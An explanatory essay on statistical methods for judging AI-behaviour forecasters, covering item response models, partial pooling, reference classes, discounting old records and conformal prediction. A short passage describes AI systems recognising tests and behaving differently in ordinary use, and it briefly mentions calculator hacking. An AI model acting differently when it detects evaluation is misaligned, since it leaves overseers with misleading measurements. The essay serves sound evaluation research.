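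In the earlier example, forecaster A had 86 hits out of 100, mostly on easy systems, and forecaster B had 67, mostly on hard ones. Comparing the totals made it seem nearly certain that A was the better forecaster. An item response model with one difficulty for each kind of system instead estimates B's skill to be about 0.5 higher than A's, with a standard error of nearly 0.6, so the probability that B is more skilled is about 0.8.

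More flexible versions add a discrimination parameter, which measures how strongly success on a question depends on skill. A question that depends on pure chance doesn't help identify who is skilled, so it should count for little. An average gives all questions the same weight, so it can rank people or programs differently than these models do. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two rankings of language models on seven groups of benchmarks and found that they agreed less when discrimination varied more between questions.

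#### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues applied such a model to forecasts from a tournament on world politics, using 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-option questions. Because participants stated probabilities, the model predicts a transformed version of the probability each person gave to the correct answer. It also allows for questions becoming easier as their closing dates approach, so that early forecasters aren't at a disadvantage.

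The team hid 30 per cent of the forecasts and tried to predict them. The full model explained about 43 per cent of the variance, compared with about 15 per cent for a model based only on the question and about 5 per cent for one based only on the forecaster. The question thus mattered more than the forecaster, at least among these committed participants.

In another test, the researchers took a small group of people, estimated each person's skill from only ten forecasts, and then estimated it again from 66 new ones. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.73 for the item response model and 0.48 for the average Brier score. The item response model's estimates were therefore more stable for short records, but they were not necessarily a better guide to accuracy, because the test compares each measure only with itself. Merkle and colleagues' model is known to have a weakness of this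 kind, because it penalises confident mistakes only lightly and so favours people who take risks.

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, therefore built a model around the Brier score itself. In a harder test of the measures, they estimated the skill of 130 forecasters from three years of the same tournament and used it to predict their average Brier scores in the fourth. Their own measure explained 39 per cent of the variance, the plain average Brier score 37 per cent, and the measure of Merkle and colleagues only 7 per cent. With a long record and mostly shared questions, the plain average predicted almost as well as the best model.

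*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied two seasons of a later tournament where people chose which questions to answer and when. The first season had 326 volunteers active enough to analyse, and the second had 547 paid participants. The study compared an item response model with two simpler measures of past accuracy. One averaged each person's forecasts after a basic adjustment for question difficulty, and the other was a hierarchical model that also adjusted for timing. The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy on later questions.

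| Basis for predicting later accuracy | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, thinking style and knowledge tests | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Simple average | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Item response model | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Past performance was a useful predictor of later accuracy, and a better one than the tests once about 20 questions had closed. In the first season, though, the number of forecasts people had made was mainly what helped at that stage, and their estimated accuracy became the better predictor only after more than 40 questions. Both models clearly beat the simple average, but the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. The hierarchical method may also have had a slight advantage because it was used to estimate the later accuracies.

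Even a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in later accuracy unexplained, partly because the later scores are noisy. Evaluators of AI systems probably need to allow for difficulty in some way, but needn't worry much about using the most elaborate model. An organisation with three evaluators and ten systems could fit only the simplest item response model. It needs that model if the evaluators worked on different systems, but not if they all forecast the same ones.

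### Are the systems exchangeable?

A sceptic could object that the hierarchical model still relies on an unrealistic assumption. It no longer treats all 100 forecasts as exchangeable, but it treats the systems as exchangeable even though they are known to differ. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne made this objection in 1972 about models of schools. Records showed that schools varied widely and that different groups of students performed differently, so he doubted that an exchangeable prior was realistic.

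Gelman replies that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Like Saunders, he would include known differences between the systems in the model, either as predictors or, if some systems resemble each other and others don't, as a mixture. If the systems' accuracies have nothing in common, the counts will probably be widely spread, so the estimated κ will be small and the model will do little pooling.

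The first part of this reply seems right, and it answers Kempthorne. The second part depends on having enough systems to estimate κ. With ten systems, the record is still quite compatible with a concentration of 32, so the estimate of κ depends more on the prior, and less on the data, than Gelman suggests.

Distinguishing exchangeable from identical systems doesn't answer every version of the objection. Suppose the ten counts fall from 10 to 4 in the order developers released the systems. Anyone who saw this would expect low accuracy on the eleventh. The hierarchical model still gives it an expected accuracy of 0.80, because under exchangeability the order carries no information. The counts can appear in 151,200 different orders, and in only one do they never rise. A reader certain that the systems were exchangeable would have to dismiss the decline as a coincidence.

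The sensible response is to replace the model with one that includes release date as a predictor. Gelman would accept this, since he treats a model as something to check against the data and revise. A strict Bayesian would be less comfortable, because on that view the prior should already express everything the reader believes, including the possibility of a trend. Before relying on the common mean, the reader should plot the counts against release date, size and whatever else is known about the systems. With ten systems, the plot will reveal a pattern only if it is strong.

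## Estimating accuracy on a system unlike the earlier ones

Release date is a useful predictor only while the trend continues. The hierarchical model's interval for the evaluator's accuracy on an eleventh system, from about 0.44 to 0.99, assumes that this system comes from the same population as the first ten. If a developer built it using a new method, even that interval may be too narrow. The interval's width reflects how much the earlier systems differed from each other, which may have little to do with how much a new method can change the evaluator's accuracy.

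One could add a third level to the model, in which each generation of systems has its own mean accuracy and these means vary around an overall mean. But an evaluator who has covered two generations has seen accuracy change between generations only once. More forecasts on the same systems would help the evaluator measure that change more precisely, but would provide almost no information about how large the next one will be.

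Suppose a forecaster was right in 45 of 50 forecasts about older systems but only 6 of 10 about the newest. If its accuracy were 0.9 on every system, it would get 6 or fewer out of 10 right only about 1 per cent of the time. The newest system may be an unusually hard one from the same population as the older systems, or the population may have changed.

### How the next system can differ

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* (2026), the call for papers for an AI evaluation workshop, lists three usual assumptions of benchmarks: independent samples from one distribution, concepts that stay the same, and passive models. A new generation of systems or a new kind of task can break the first two. An evaluator with a good record of predicting refusals in short chats may have no particular skill at forecasting what the same system will do in a day of unattended programming.

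The third assumption fails when a system recognises a test. Suppose a system always refuses a certain request in a recognisable test but refuses it only half the time in ordinary use. An evaluator who always predicts "will refuse" could score 50 out of 50 in the tests but be right only half the time in ordinary use. Recognition is common enough to worry about, since GPT-5.2 identified nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests as tests. The direct remedy is to score forecasts on behaviour in ordinary use.

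A system or its developer can also react to the forecast. A developer who reads that a model will leak its instructions may fix the fault before release, and the forecast then turns out wrong because the developer acted on it. In the extreme case, a system that reads each yes/no forecast and does the opposite makes every forecast wrong, however good the evaluator's earlier record.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can stay well calibrated despite some reactions from the system being forecast. Suppose that, after reading a forecast of p, the system does X with probability 1 − 0.8p. Setting this equal to p gives p ≈ 0.56, so an evaluator who publishes 56 per cent will be well calibrated. Such a value exists whenever the probability of X changes continuously with p, because a continuous function from the interval 0 to 1 into itself must equal p at some point. The forecast isn't very informative,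 though, since it would be right only 56 per cent of the time if scored as a plain "yes". Keeping forecasts sealed until the outcome is known avoids the reaction, but a record of sealed forecasts is weak evidence about published ones.

### The reference-class problem

This difficulty is an instance of what philosophers call the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of success can differ between them. Suppose the next forecast is about whether the newest system will complete a task with software tools. The evaluator was right in 45 of 50 forecasts about older systems, including 19 of the 20 about systems from the same developer and 7 of the 10 about tasks with tools. It was right in 6 of 10 forecasts about the newest system. Its hit rate is therefore 0.90, 0.95, 0.70 or 0.60, depending on the class, and there is a reason to apply each rate to the next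 forecast.

Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here the narrowest class with any forecasts is tool tasks on the newest system, and it contains only a handful. A class limited to this exact task on this exact version has no track record.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including versions of the subjective one that Bayesians use. Many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek thought the versions of these interpretations that escape the problem do so by giving no guidance about what to believe. His argument seems right for track records. Pooling all 60 forecasts means choosing the broadest class, and using only the last ten means choosing a narrow one. Partial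 pooling compromises between classes, but only between those the reader has built into the model.

Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as basic. A hit would then have no unconditional probability, only a probability given some condition, such as that the forecast concerns an older system or a task with tools. He conceded that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because someone who has to act still needs to know which condition to use. Evidence about how quickly predictions become less accurate as systems change can narrow the choice.

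### How predictions carry over to stronger systems

The best evidence comes from attempts to save money on benchmarks. Researchers test a new model on a few questions, then use the complete results of earlier models to predict its overall score. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the main experiments, every method used a new model's answers to only 50 questions.

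They ran the comparison twice. The first time, they split the models at random, so that the new ones resembled the old. The second time, they used the weakest half of the models to predict the strongest 30 per cent, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better system. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
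|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On stronger models, the regression that did best on similar models had almost three times the error of a plain average. Going from 50 questions to 200 cut the plain average's error by more than half but the regression's only from 12.8 to 11.1, because most of the regression's error came from applying a relationship that didn't hold for the stronger models. An evaluator's old record can mislead in the same way if a reader keeps giving it a large weight as new results come in.

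The method in the last row of the table uses old models more cautiously. It starts from the new model's own average and corrects for how easy or hard the sampled questions happen to be. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of 50 random questions right, and a predictor trained on older models' results expected 70 per cent on those questions and 65 per cent on the rest of a large benchmark. The sample was probably a little too easy, so the method subtracts the 5-point difference and estimates about 55 per cent. If the predictor is 20 points too low everywhere, the difference stays the same and the estimate is unaffected. This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for stronger models, though only by about 13 per cent on average with 50 questions and 2 per cent with 200.

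Zhang and colleagues also found that most methods made larger errors on models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed more from that of the earlier models. Their second experiment is a harsh test because it leaves out every model between the weakest half and the top 30 per cent, while a typical new release is a smaller step from earlier models. Better methods may also exist. Tironi and colleagues cite BayesAME, a 2026 method that chooses its test questions as it goes along and can beat a random-sample average on stronger models.

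*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts the capabilities of new models from pairwise judgements that involve older reference models, and its predictions were clearly worse when the reference models were much older. For models from early 2026, the prediction error in science was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with models from early 2025, and 10.39 with models from 2023. The researchers also fixed the reference models and predicted models up to two periods older or newer. Error grew with the distance in time, and they found no significant difference between predicting older models and predicting newer ones. If this holds generally, the error comes more from new systems being different than from their being stronger.

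*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) studied language models trained on text from one year and tested on text from another, and found that direction did matter. The models did best on text from nearby years, and their performance fell more when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. This doesn't really conflict with the earlier result, which is about changes in the models rather than in the text. Both results support giving recent results more weight than old ones.

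Predictions can also get worse when the system stays the same but the kind of task changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their prediction programs on models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and then applied them to the same models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems. The predictions got worse, especially in calibration. The best combinations of model and program also changed, so the prediction program with the best record on familiar tasks may not be the best one for unfamiliar tasks.

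All of this evidence concerns capability, meaning whether a system gets an answer right. Forecasts of refusal or deception might carry over to a new kind of system better or worse than forecasts of capability do.

### Counting old forecasts for less

A simple response is to count each old forecast as a fraction a of a new one, so the 45 old hits and 5 old misses become 45a and 5a. Under a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1 + 45a + 6, 1 + 5a + 4). Statisticians call this a power prior because it raises the probability of the old record to the power a.

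| Weight on old forecasts | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval | Probability of exactly 6 in 10, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full pooling) | Beta(52, 10) | 0.84 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.025 |
| 1/5 | Beta(16, 6) | 0.73 | 0.53–0.89 | 0.071 |
| 0 (new record alone) | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 0.31–0.83 | 0.091 |

The estimate ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the weight given to the old record, and the data don't determine which weight is right. The last column gives the probability that a reader using each weight would have assigned to the new results before seeing them. The results are nearly three times as probable with a weight of one fifth as with full pooling, but only 1.3 times as probable with the old record ignored as with a weight of one fifth. A reader who picks the weight after seeing the results can get almost any estimate in the range, so it's best to fix the weight beforehand and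 give a reason for it.

The reason should be an estimate of how much accuracy changes between generations. Suppose it changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ. As an estimate of the new accuracy, the hit rate from n old forecasts then has two sources of error: chance, with variance θ(1 − θ)/n, and the change itself, with variance τ². If m forecasts about the new generation would give an equally precise estimate, then

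m = θ(1 − θ) / [θ(1 − θ)/n + τ²]

If θ = 0.9, n = 50 and τ = 0.085, then m ≈ 10. Counting 50 old forecasts as 10 is therefore reasonable for someone who expects accuracy to change by 8 or 9 percentage points between generations. The obvious way to estimate τ is from how much the evaluator's accuracy changed between earlier generations, after subtracting the variation due to chance. If there were no earlier changes of generation, other evaluators' records may help.

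Giving each old forecast a fixed fraction of a new one's weight can overstate the value of a long record. With the same τ, the formula counts 500 old forecasts as about 12 new ones, and even an unlimited number would count as about 12. A weight of one fifth would count the 500 as 100. A long record therefore needs a maximum on the total weight of its old forecasts.

Discounting the old record reduces its weight without any assumption about whether it overstates or understates accuracy on the new system. Before the ten new results are included, the discount lowers the estimate only from 0.88 to 0.83, because the uniform prior is centred on 0.5. A reader who has reason to think that newer systems are harder to predict should also lower the prior mean.

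### Reweighting by features

The evaluator's drop from 45 in 50 to 6 in 10 might have a more specific cause. The old forecasts comprised 40 about requests that needed only text, with 38 hits, and 10 about tasks with tools, with 7 hits. Suppose only 3 of the 10 forecasts about the newest system concerned text and the other 7 concerned tools. If the evaluator's accuracy on each kind of task is the same as before, its expected hit rate on the new mix is

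0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775

At these accuracies the evaluator would get 6 or fewer out of 10 right about 16 per cent of the time, so the change in tasks could account for most of the drop. The calculation is equivalent to weighting each old text forecast by 0.3/0.8 and each old tool forecast by 0.7/0.2, the ratios of new shares to old ones. The new estimate is less precise than the old hit rate, with a standard error of about 0.10 instead of about 0.04, because it depends mostly on ten forecasts.

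Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each kind of task carries over to the new system, which statisticians call the covariate shift assumption. It is more plausible for some features than for others. Zhou and colleagues define their 18 scales of task demands in written rubrics that don't refer to any group of AI systems, whereas the scales produced by item response models and factor analysis depend strongly on the systems and benchmarks used to produce them. Predictions from the rubrics were more accurate than predictions from programs that worked from the text itself, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. But even the rubric-based predictions got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, so good features don't capture everything that changes.

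The method also needs overlap: the old record must contain some cases of every kind that the new system will face. Suppose the newest system can also work unattended for several days, and a fifth of the coming forecasts will concern such runs. The old record has none, so their weight would be 0.2 divided by zero. A statistical model may still estimate accuracy on these forecasts, but only by extending a pattern from shorter tasks, and no forecast in the record tests whether that pattern continues.

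### Bounds for unfamiliar cases

When there is no overlap, the reader can leave the accuracy on unfamiliar cases open and calculate what follows. If a share ε of the coming forecasts is wholly unfamiliar and the evaluator's accuracy on the rest is θ, overall accuracy is (1 − ε)θ plus ε times the unknown accuracy. That unknown lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so overall accuracy lies between

(1 − ε)θ and (1 − ε)θ + ε

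With ε = 0.2 and θ = 0.775, the bounds are 0.62 and 0.82. The distance between them is always ε, and more forecasts of the familiar kind can't reduce it. Even an evaluator who never made a mistake on familiar cases would be guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.8. The bounds also treat θ as known, so a cautious reader would widen them to allow for its standard error.

People can do worse than a coin on unfamiliar cases when a familiar rule stops working, as the participants who predicted GPT-4's answers did on questions that reversed an assumption. That makes it unsafe to raise the lower bound to 0.72 here by assuming that the evaluator will do at least as well as a coin on such cases.

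Choosing ε is the harder problem. Someone can count the requests of a new type, but a case can look familiar and still differ in a way that affects accuracy. OpenAI's simulation badly underestimated calculator hacking, which the team already knew of and tracked, so counting only new kinds of misbehaviour as unfamiliar would have missed it. The bounds are most useful for finding how large ε would have to be to change a decision. If an evaluator has θ = 0.9, for instance, its accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 0.8 as long as no more than 11 per cent of cases are unfamiliar.

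### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a forecast without assuming a particular prior or distribution. It suits numerical forecasts, such as the percentage of requests that a system will refuse. Suppose an evaluator has made such forecasts for 19 systems and recorded the size of each error. To get a 90 per cent interval for a twentieth system, the evaluator takes the 18th smallest error, say 7 percentage points, and extends the interval that far on either side of the new forecast. If all 20 errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90 per cent.

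Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out what remains of this guarantee when the errors are not exchangeable. Their version gives each old error a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and gives the new, unknown error a weight of 1 and treats it as infinitely large. The interval then uses the smallest error size at which the accumulated weight reaches 90 per cent of the total. If the target is 1 − α, the probability that the interval contains the true value is at least

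1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping the new case with old case i would matter. It is the total variation distance between the sequences of errors with and without the swap, which is the most that the swap could change the probability of any event. It is 0 if the swap would be undetectable and 1 if someone could always detect it.

The formula gives the worst-case loss of coverage from using old forecasts. Suppose the evaluator's 50 old forecasts and 10 new ones had all been forecasts of percentages, that the new ones are exchangeable with the next forecast, and that nothing is known about the old ones, so their dᵢ could be as high as 1. If every forecast gets full weight, the old ones have 50/61 of the total weight, and a nominal 90 per cent interval is guaranteed only 8 per cent coverage. If the old forecasts get a weight of one fifth each,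 the guarantee is 42 per cent. If they get no weight, it is the full 90 per cent, but the interval has to be as wide as the largest of the ten new errors.

The guarantee is much better when change is gradual. Suppose the cases are independent, the weights shrink by a factor ρ with each step into the past, and the distribution moves by at most δ per step. The loss of coverage is then at most 2δ/(1 − ρ), which is 4 percentage points for ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.001. After an abrupt change k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.95, that is 60 points after ten steps and 5 points after sixty. For the first forecast after the change, the limit is 100 points, so coverage is not guaranteed. Making the weights shrink faster doesn't solve this, because with ρ = 0.9 the old errors never reach 90 per cent of the total weight, which makes a 90 per cent interval infinitely wide.

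In simulations by Barber and colleagues, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90 per cent target contained the true value 83.5 per cent of the time when the data changed abruptly twice, and 83.8 per cent when the data drifted. Giving each observation 1 per cent less weight than the next raised these figures to 88.4 and 88.8 per cent. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, the same weighting raised coverage from 85.2 to 89.0 per cent and widened the intervals by about 7 per cent. These series had hundreds or thousands of observations, whereas an evaluator may have only ten.

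The bound depends only on the evaluator's errors, so a new generation can differ from the old in many ways without any loss of coverage, provided that those errors are about as large as before. The method can be used without knowing the rate of change, and if the errors turn out to be exchangeable, the weights don't weaken the guarantee. By contrast, a method by Tibshirani and colleagues, which reweights by features, requires the ratio of new to old shares to be known or well estimated.

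But nobody can calculate the distances dᵢ from old forecasts alone, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case that doesn't resemble the earlier ones. The reader also has to fix the weights in advance, or the simple bound no longer applies. The loss is subtracted from the target, so it matters most when the target is strict. A loss of 4 points raises a 10 per cent chance of error to 14 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance to 5 per cent.

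Coverage is also an average over cases. If a fifth of systems are hard, 90 per cent intervals could contain the true value for every easy system but only half of the hard ones. The method is even less useful for yes/no forecasts, because it can answer "yes or no", which is always correct. Its guarantee therefore can't replace an estimate of the probability that the evaluator's next forecast is a hit.
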